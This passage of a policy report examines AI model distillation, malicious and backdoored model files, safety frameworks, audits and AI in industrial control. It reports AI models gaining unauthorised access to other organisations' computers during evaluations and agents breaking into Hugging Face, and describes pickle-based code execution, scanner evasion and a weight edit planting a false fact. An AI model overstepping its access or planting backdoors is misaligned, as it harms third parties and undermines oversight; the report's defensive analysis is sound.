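On 8 September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They alleged that the campaigns had run since at least late 2024 and had also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

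The advisory identifies which company targeted which model, but it is weaker independent corroboration than it appears, because the agencies drew partly on what the developers had already published. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, for example, that the agencies cite proxy networks from industry disclosures. The agencies also repeat the account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch. They offer no direct evidence for their view that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

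The agencies dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But most of the American models they list for DeepSeek, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 of December 2024, so they can only have contributed to later versions.

The agencies' accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model on general sale, attracted the most attention. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases. The short gap is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which could fit into two weeks. Anthropic's September account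 does little to settle this, since most of the Moonshot requests it describes went to Opus, a less capable model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

#### What the companies and China answered

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

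American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a US developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model (Fortune, 2026). But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids this use of Claude. Several researchers told Shen's newspaper or wrote online that a model's output is not copyrighted, so taking it can't be theft of intellectual property. They may well be right about copyright, but the fake identities and stolen cards would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers. People can defend distillation by arguing that everybody does it, but that isn't evidence that these companies didn't.

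A model calling itself Claude is popular but weak evidence that it was trained on Anthropic's data, because the public web contains a lot of text written by Claude and the model could pick up the name there. Users noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign of such training.

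#### How providers detect it

A request to explain a data analysis step by step looks innocent on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill. Anthropic looks for such repetition, and for accounts that share payment methods or send traffic at coordinated times. It also runs classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. To identify the company behind the requests, it compares network addresses and the technical details attached to them. Some of these technical details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The three agencies suggest also watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, since ordinary customers build up gradually.

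Providers have to look at groups of accounts because judging accounts one at a time would hurt too many honest customers. For example, a provider might have 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones.

That makes it awkward for the agencies to recommend that providers give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, which is meant to keep distillers from noticing and switching accounts. A hospital or utility flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and wouldn't know why. For critical sectors, identity checks seem better, and Anthropic already requires them when it sees signs of abuse. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the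 model's reasoning.

#### Why this is not theft of weights

In distillation, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the distiller has to train a different model with its own chips, data and engineers. Network isolation and caps on outgoing data don't prevent it, because the answers leave through the same channel as every customer's answers. Unlike a theft of weights, distillation gives the developer a record of every request, which is how Anthropic could count the requests.

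Distillation is cheap compared with original research. Fortune gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, they would have cost about $7.6 million at that price, and Alibaba was using cheaper models. How much the answers improved Alibaba's own models is unknown, because only Alibaba could train the same model with and without them and compare the results.

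### Model files that attack the person who loads them

Anyone who downloads a model is in the opposite position from a developer guarding its weights. The danger is in what arrives.

The most direct attack uses the file format. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, a format from the Python programming language. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that starts any program. The program runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model is used. In February 2024 the security company JFrog described a model on Hugging Face that connected to an outside server and gave whoever was at the other end control of the machine.

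Estimates of how common such files are differ enormously:

| Scan of Hugging Face | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, *Models Are Codes* (2024) | 705,000 models | 91 malicious models |
| JFrog (February 2024) | Models then on the site | About 100 malicious models |
| Protect AI (April 2025) | 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models |

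The first row amounts to about one model in 7,700 and the last to roughly one in 27. Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Zhao and colleagues counted only models they had confirmed as malicious, while Protect AI, which sells scanning software, counted anything that looked risky. JFrog, which sells a competing product, said in 2025 that more than 96% of other scanners' alerts on the site were false alarms and that those scanners had missed 25 malicious models. The lower figures are therefore probably closer to the number of real attacks, but they leave out attacks the scanners could not recognise. For example, some attackers have put the harmful instruction at the start of a deliberately broken file. The scanner stops with an error, but a computer loading the file runs the instruction before it reaches the broken part. All these counts are at least a year and a half old.

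A model can also be harmful when its file contains only numbers. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. Its score on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded the edited model under a name one letter different from that of the original's maker, EleutherAI. No file scanner would have detected the change, because the file contained no code. Scanners would also miss a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data, for the same reason.

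### File formats, signatures and bills of materials

**Safer file formats** deal with the first kind of attack. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores the numbers and a short description of their arrangement, with no instructions to run. Newer versions of PyTorch also block arbitrary instructions in pickle files by default. Opening a safetensors file is unlikely to start a program, provided the software reading it has no flaws of its own, but other parts of the download can still carry code. Some models come with Python scripts that the user must agree to run, and in 2024 researchers found that a popular program for running models could be made to execute code hidden in a template for formatting conversations. Safetensors also doesn't prevent tampering with the weights themselves, so the edited GPT-J would still have given its false answer about the moon.

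**Model signing** helps buyers detect a substituted model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A utility company that checks the signature can tell whether its copy exactly matches the one the signer approved. As with signed datasets, the signer may still be dishonest or deceived. The buyer also has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have validly signed its altered model under the misspelled name, and a hurried engineer might have accepted it.

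**A bill of materials** is a list of what went into a product. For an AI system it can include the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and their licences. Two common software standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these. Like a provenance ledger, the list is most useful after somebody finds a problem, because a water utility can then see within minutes whether its control-room assistant uses the affected base model. But signing the list only proves who wrote it, and nobody can easily check from the finished weights whether the supplier left out a dataset.

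With all three, the utility would know that the files are safe to open, that they came from the vendor unaltered, and what the vendor says is in them. It would still have to test how the assistant behaves.

### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

A bill of materials matters more when the base model comes from a country that the buyer's government distrusts, and this is now common. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and DoorDash gives some lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune. Price is an obvious reason. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 for Fable.

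On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling this trend a security risk. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

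Their concern combines several risks that call for different responses. Data sent to a service hosted in China may reach the Chinese government, but a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers sends nothing there. The developer also cannot switch off weights that a customer already has. Dependence is a slower problem, because a company that has tuned its products around Kimi needs new versions to keep up with competitors, and Moonshot might stop publishing them.

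Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to judge. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested code written by DeepSeek-R1. About 19% of it had serious security flaws under ordinary instructions, and 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose, and the increase may be a side effect of training the model to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The flaws would matter to a plant engineer whatever their cause. The test covered only one model, which others have long since overtaken. No published test has found a deliberately planted backdoor in a leading Chinese open-weight model, but this is only mildly reassuring because triggers are hard to guess.

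The best argument on the other side comes from Hugging Face's response when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The company investigated with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A passage quoted below Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company. Built-in restrictions in hosted American models can block requests involving attack code, even from defenders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) includes the argument that defenders under attack "need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes". Applying for special access to a closed model would take too long.

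This is a strong case for having an open-weight model ready. An American model of similar quality would serve just as well, so the case is consistent with the House chairs' wish to fund alternatives, but it conflicts with an immediate ban unless those alternatives already exist. A ban limited to systems that control physical equipment seems easier to defend than one covering all infrastructure companies, because an investigator's tool that only reads log files can do much less harm.

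### The cases nobody reports

Public cases are a skewed sample of what has happened. The Llama leak became known within days because the leaker wanted attention. Google took over a year and a half to discover Ding's main uploads, and did so partly because of his sales pitch. OpenAI knew about its intruder within months and kept quiet. A careful thief who works for a state and steals from a company reluctant to disclose the theft could escape notice. The absence of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is therefore consistent with none or a few having occurred, but it suggests that criminals do not routinely steal such weights and sell them openly.

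Distillation is overrepresented for the opposite reason. Providers log every request, and American developers gain from publicizing distillation. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its competitors. Its counts may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them because the account records contain customers' data and would help distillers avoid detection if published.

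The Ding case is unusual because both sides could examine the evidence in court. In January an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". By August the judge had found ample proof of the theft but too little evidence linking it to the Chinese government. The distillation allegations have not been tested this way. An independent examiner with confidential access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's account records could report separately on whether the traffic was distillation and how firmly it can be traced to each company named.

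## What developers disclose, what the law requires and what auditors check

An outside examiner needs a claim to check, and most public claims about the security of model weights appear in developers' safety frameworks, which describe how a company will respond as its models become more dangerous. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but laws in Europe and California now require some of what they contain.

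### Anthropic's promises since 2024

Anthropic has published an unusual amount of detail about its security. Its early policy tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels, and in October 2024 it listed the controls it planned for the third level, ASL-3. Engineers would have no permanent access to the model weights, and anyone who needed temporary access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to sweep for bugging devices, hire attackers to simulate an insider, and set up decoys, such as fake model weights, to detect intruders.

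Anthropic first switched on ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers employees with access, who are among the most likely thieves. A customer who assumed that ASL-3 meant SL3 would therefore overestimate the protection against them.

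Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers make them too. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July therefore separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

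Anthropic recommends stronger security for model weights across the industry than it commits to itself, saying of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It recommends the same for a model that could automate AI research, along with controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and use AI systems to search them for threats.

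Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will determine how fast the field moves. This argument only partly applies to security. SL4 protection achieves little if a rival keeps an equally capable model at SL2, because a thief will steal from the rival instead. But a developer with a clear lead holds weights that a thief cannot get anywhere else. Anthropic accepts this, and promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself would decide whether it was clearly ahead.

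About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. Anthropic must also get an outside review of its regular Risk Report when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must know how to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities. The selection criteria do not include experience breaking into well-defended networks, which a reviewer would need to judge whether a spy could steal the weights.

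Anthropic grades its own progress on a separate list of safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one that it completed in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around Anthropic's biological-weapons filters at least as well as participants in its public reward programme do. Anthropic could set a similarly measurable goal for protecting model weights, tested by attempts to smuggle out a dummy file.

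### How other developers' promises differ

The other large developers' frameworks are harder to compare because each company chose its own triggers and vocabulary. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so the table shows how the approaches differed in 2025 and may not match what each company promises now.

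| Developer | Attacker named | What triggers stronger security | Security promised or recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Depends on the threshold, up to top-tier states in the industry recommendations | Help with biological or chemical weapons; automated AI research | ASL-3 as its own plan; about SL4 for the industry |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Those matching RAND's levels | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; faster or automated AI research | From SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks to SL4 for automated AI research |
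| OpenAI (2025) | No class named | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Layered defences, access management, outside security audits |
| Meta (2025) | No class named | "High" or "critical" risk in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry | Access for a small group; protection against theft as far as is practicable |
| xAI (2025) | A motivated attacker who is not a state | No separate trigger for theft | Security "sufficient" to stop that attacker |
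| DeepSeek | None | None | Publishes the weights of its main models |

xAI's claim is the easiest to test because the company names an attacker and says the attacker will fail. Meta's is the hardest because Meta promises to protect models at the most dangerous level from theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, a standard that almost any level of security could meet.

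DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed general safety commitments in December 2024 on matters such as testing and the security of data and infrastructure. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, but it still has secrets to protect before release.

Even companies that publish detailed frameworks use different standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on several, including NIST's general catalogue of controls, an accountants' standard called SOC 2 and RAND's own security levels. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company has suitable controls and, in the fuller version, whether it operated them over a period. A favorable report is useful evidence that a company isn't careless, but it doesn't establish that an attack by a criminal syndicate or a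 state would fail. No public audit of any of the six developers appears to have tested that directly.

### Duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give both the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. This requirement has applied since August 2025 to developers that sell such models in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

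A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet the duty. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. They agree to keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, screen staff and, where appropriate, bring in independent security reviewers. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but can argue that other measures are adequate.

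The European rules may not cover models that are never released. The Act regulates models that developers place on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that. The code calls for protection throughout a model's life, but a developer that never releases a model can argue that the duty does not apply. This could leave out models such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a company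 with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately.

SB 53's list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if this leads to death or injury. Under that heading, a developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model without hurting anyone, even though the stolen copy could cause harm years later. The European code is better designed on this point because the breach itself triggers the report.

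The penalties differ too. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Enforcement is at an early stage, partly because the Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026. By early December, neither authority appears to have announced a fine over the protection of model weights. The lack of fines is weak evidence about compliance, because outsiders cannot see most of the relevant facts and four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

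### Federal arrangements in the United States

The US government relies mainly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the postponement to objections from industry. The order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. Its aims include protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But early access mainly helps officials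 find out what a model can do, which they could learn without examining how its developer guards the weights.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump has adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

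1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outsider checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The structure resembles financial auditing and could support security if the companies apply it to model theft, but the controls that Mascellino lists mostly concern how models behave rather than theft. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

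In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed it as not yet enacted. Developers might no longer have to publish how they protect unreleased weights if Congress adopted the framework without an equivalent requirement.

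### What an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. RAND's security levels instead describe how strong a company's defences are. A company could have SL4 defences that nobody has examined closely, or a thorough audit could find that its defences are poor.

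| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; questions to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; logs, incident records, interviews and a partial view inside the systems | Negligence, basic security failures, selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
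| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

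An audit's level affects how well it can test the claim that a criminal group with no inside help cannot copy a model's weights during 2027. An AAL-1 auditor mostly queries the model and relies on the company's word for the rest, so the audit would provide almost no evidence about theft. An AAL-2 auditor could interview security staff, read about past incidents and discover that the company ignores its own access rules. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to have directly verified every important part of a company's information security only at AAL-3.

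They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The recommended levels would therefore greatly improve the checking of claims about how models behave, but would improve the checking of claims about stolen weights much less. A developer could narrow this gap by commissioning a separate security audit, with hired attackers, alongside an AAL-2 assessment.

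The prices are very uncertain, but they are small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Finding qualified auditors and giving them enough access is probably harder than paying them. Auditors may need training records, minutes of decisions, private interviews with staff and access to the model without its safety filters. They also need to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company is running. A software change can invalidate the findings within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to list its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true.

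Auditors may also lack independence, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from AAL-3 upward, payment from someone other than the audited company. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their list of what each level would miss counts in their favour, because publishing it goes against that interest.

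### When the auditor becomes a way in

SL3 and SL4 depend on giving very few people access to the weights. A thorough audit adds people from another organisation to that group, with their own laptops, passwords and colleagues. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this conflict for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

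Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks of giving evaluators access to a model. Somebody could use an evaluator's access to steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it or learn how to get past its safeguards. An evaluator might also expose confidential material by accident, lose a password to a hacker or still have access after the evaluation because nobody remembered to remove it. An evaluator who can only send questions creates less danger than one with access to the model's internals, training data or computing infrastructure, so the researchers map the risks against six types of access. Their severity ratings, like RAND's feasibility scores, are expert judgements and are not based on counts of actual breaches.

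Evaluations can also put other organisations at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and they reached the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Nobody stole any weights, but the incidents show that a mistake at an evaluator can have serious effects that the developer's own security cannot always prevent.

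Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access that their test requires, for a limited time, and stating in the contract who is responsible for each control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could also summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to see, though they would have to trust the summary. For weights, working on the developer's premises seems clearly better than sending a copy, because the auditor can watch the access controls in operation and try to defeat them without taking the file away.

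### Lessons from reactors, chemical plants and hospitals

Other industries have long had to prove their security to outsiders. Mitch and colleagues compared US regimes for nuclear power, chemical plants, health records, electricity, payment cards and government contractors. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight. Between January and March 2025, they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

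They conclude that a regime needs four things: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for those who fail. Requirements should also match the size of the risk, and the companies affected should have a say in them. When one of the four is weak, more companies fall short:

- **Electricity.** The industry's reliability body ran a voluntary regime for years, and some companies did not fully follow it. The body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005.
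- **Health care.** Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces the privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints rose sharply.
- **Chemical plants.** The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some plants found it irrelevant. Its legal authority to enforce the regime then expired in 2023.
- **Payment cards.** Some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

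Of the industries compared with AI, nuclear power is the most strictly regulated. The government licenses each plant's operator and can require safeguards, because an accident would harm many people who have no connection with the company. Mitch and colleagues argue that the case for similar control over AI depends on how dangerous people expect frontier models to become, which is not yet clear from the history of AI.

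They outline four options for AI: security standards enforced by the government, a security approval for developers that want federal contracts, certification by an industry body, and self-regulation with government help. They rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also expect them to burden companies most. They rate self-regulation lowest on all three. The September accord is closest to self-regulation, though its outside audits and board committees go beyond what many companies had done before. The electricity industry's experience suggests that some signatories will eventually fall short unless somebody can compel them to comply.

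This is reasonable evidence about how such regimes fail, but much weaker evidence about which regime prevents the most thefts or attacks. Mitch and colleagues say too little public data exists to tell. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies, and a change of administration made some federal experts reluctant to take part.

### What a small group of experts would do first

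The July 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues gives some idea of how specialists prioritize auditing. More than 20 people from industry, government and civil society contributed through structured interviews and a workshop, and they ranked projects separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Methods for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. The top three were a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do, in that order.

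A public library of AI security tools and guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for the most demanding attack tests and plans for responding to incidents. Information sharing ranks sixth, so it did well on both measures. It would also help auditors, who could learn which controls had failed at other companies. A deterrence strategy may matter more than any of these, but it requires government decisions, while a group of companies could start sharing incident reports within months.

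With so few participants, a difference of one or two places means very little. There are also conflicts of interest beyond the authorship already described. Researchers from Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits, helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and the project that came second for cost-effectiveness would directly support Irregular's business. Another co-author, who did the work while at RAND, has since co-founded Watertight AI, whose monitoring tools for AI agents match several of the recommendations. RAND told its independent peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for signs of bias in the method. The disclosure is admirably specific, but a repeat of the exercise designed by people with no commercial interest in the results would be more convincing.

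### How much to publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. An intruder could use a published list of a server's monitoring tools to evade them, and a thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit could copy data slowly enough to stay under it. Anthropic's policy allows the company to withhold material to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to comply with the law. SB 53 allows redactions for similar reasons.

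Cryptographers have long held, following Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Defences that work only while outsiders don't know about them may fail as soon as an employee leaves. The principle suits encryption and access rules well, but it suits guards' schedules and decoys less well, because a decoy stops working once a thief can recognise it. Anthropic's announcement that it would use fake weights probably does little harm, and may make a thief doubt a real file, as long as the company doesn't say where the fakes are.

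Vague promises also do harm, mostly to outsiders. A hospital cannot compare "appropriate" security at one supplier with "robust" security at another, and a regulator cannot show that either promise is false. When Anthropic published a narrower ASL-3 security promise in May 2025, it revealed to foreign intelligence services that ASL-3 was not designed to stop a recruited employee. Those services could have guessed this, but customers and legislators probably could not have, and without the published wording they would have had no way to notice the change.

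A developer can publish most of the useful information without the dangerous details. It could name the attacker it expects to stop, the models and period covered, the date of the last independent test, and whether the testers reached the weights. It could show the list of controls and the testers' methods only to an auditor. Anthropic already does something similar with its Risk Reports, marking each redaction in the public version and giving a brief reason where it can. Outside reviewers who see the fuller text may publish their disagreement. Announcing a failed test immediately would invite an attack, so the developer could delay publication for a fixed period while it repairs the weakness, as software companies commonly do with newly discovered flaws, provided that the auditor sets the deadline.

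## AI in power, water and industrial control: guidance and test-bed studies

The effects an AI system could have on a utility's pumps depend on how the utility connects it to the plant, so even a thorough audit of the developer cannot determine them. Government agencies have published advice on connecting AI to plants, and researchers have run experiments on test beds, which are small or simulated plants that they can attack without disrupting a real water supply.

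### How control systems differ from office computers

Restarting the computer that controls a chlorine pump, unlike restarting an office computer, could leave water untreated. Engineers therefore put physical safety first and keeping the process running second, with confidentiality usually well behind. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, contrasts an AI model failing at a bank, which might give a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with an AI-enabled control system failing at a utility, which might cut off power or water.

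Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which control much of the equipment in a plant, are small, rugged computers that repeatedly read sensors, apply fixed rules, and send commands to pumps and valves. A wrong command can move machinery within moments, and a late one can be just as harmful. CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow for some of these control loops.

Utilities also keep equipment much longer than offices do, often fifteen years for a controller and more for a pump, compared with perhaps four for a laptop. Engineers rarely update the software because they may have to stop the process and test it again. AI vendors, by contrast, may replace a model several times a year, so a utility that accepts each new version has to either repeat its tests or run a model it has not tested.

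Most companies are still cautious about using AI agents in industrial control. According to an article from IEEE, the engineers' association, most deployments are at the earliest stage, in which agents watch equipment and flag anomalies for people to review.

### Four principles from nine agencies

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents. It has four principles:

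1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how AI fails, how developers build it securely, and how to check its output against other evidence, such as a second gauge or the sound of a motor.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. The operator should ask whether a simpler, established tool would do the job, then deal with data security, vendors and integration.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Named people should be responsible for the system, and the operator should test it and include it in existing security audits.
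4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. People should be able to watch the system, overrule it and run the plant without it.

The second principle is probably the most useful, because a utility that decides it doesn't need AI avoids all the new risks. The agencies illustrate it with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The example sets good targets, but the only risk it names is replacing equipment too early, and missing a failing generator would be worse.

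### Where AI may sit and how data should leave

The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into levels.

| Level | What is there | AI use the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers such as PLCs | Small, pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or help hold a safe state |
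| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, possibly working on exported plant data |

Language models typically belong at the top, in the business networks. They can invent plausible facts and may answer the same question differently on different days. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, which is unusually blunt for a document made up mostly of recommendations to "consider" and "evaluate". They are less strict about other AI that controls equipment directly, and advise operators to limit it unless a person can step in.

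For data, the agencies prefer a push-based design, in which the control network sends selected readings out and the AI system never gets a standing connection back in. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that keeps an audit record. With these measures, an intruder who takes over the AI system has no ready-made route to the controllers.

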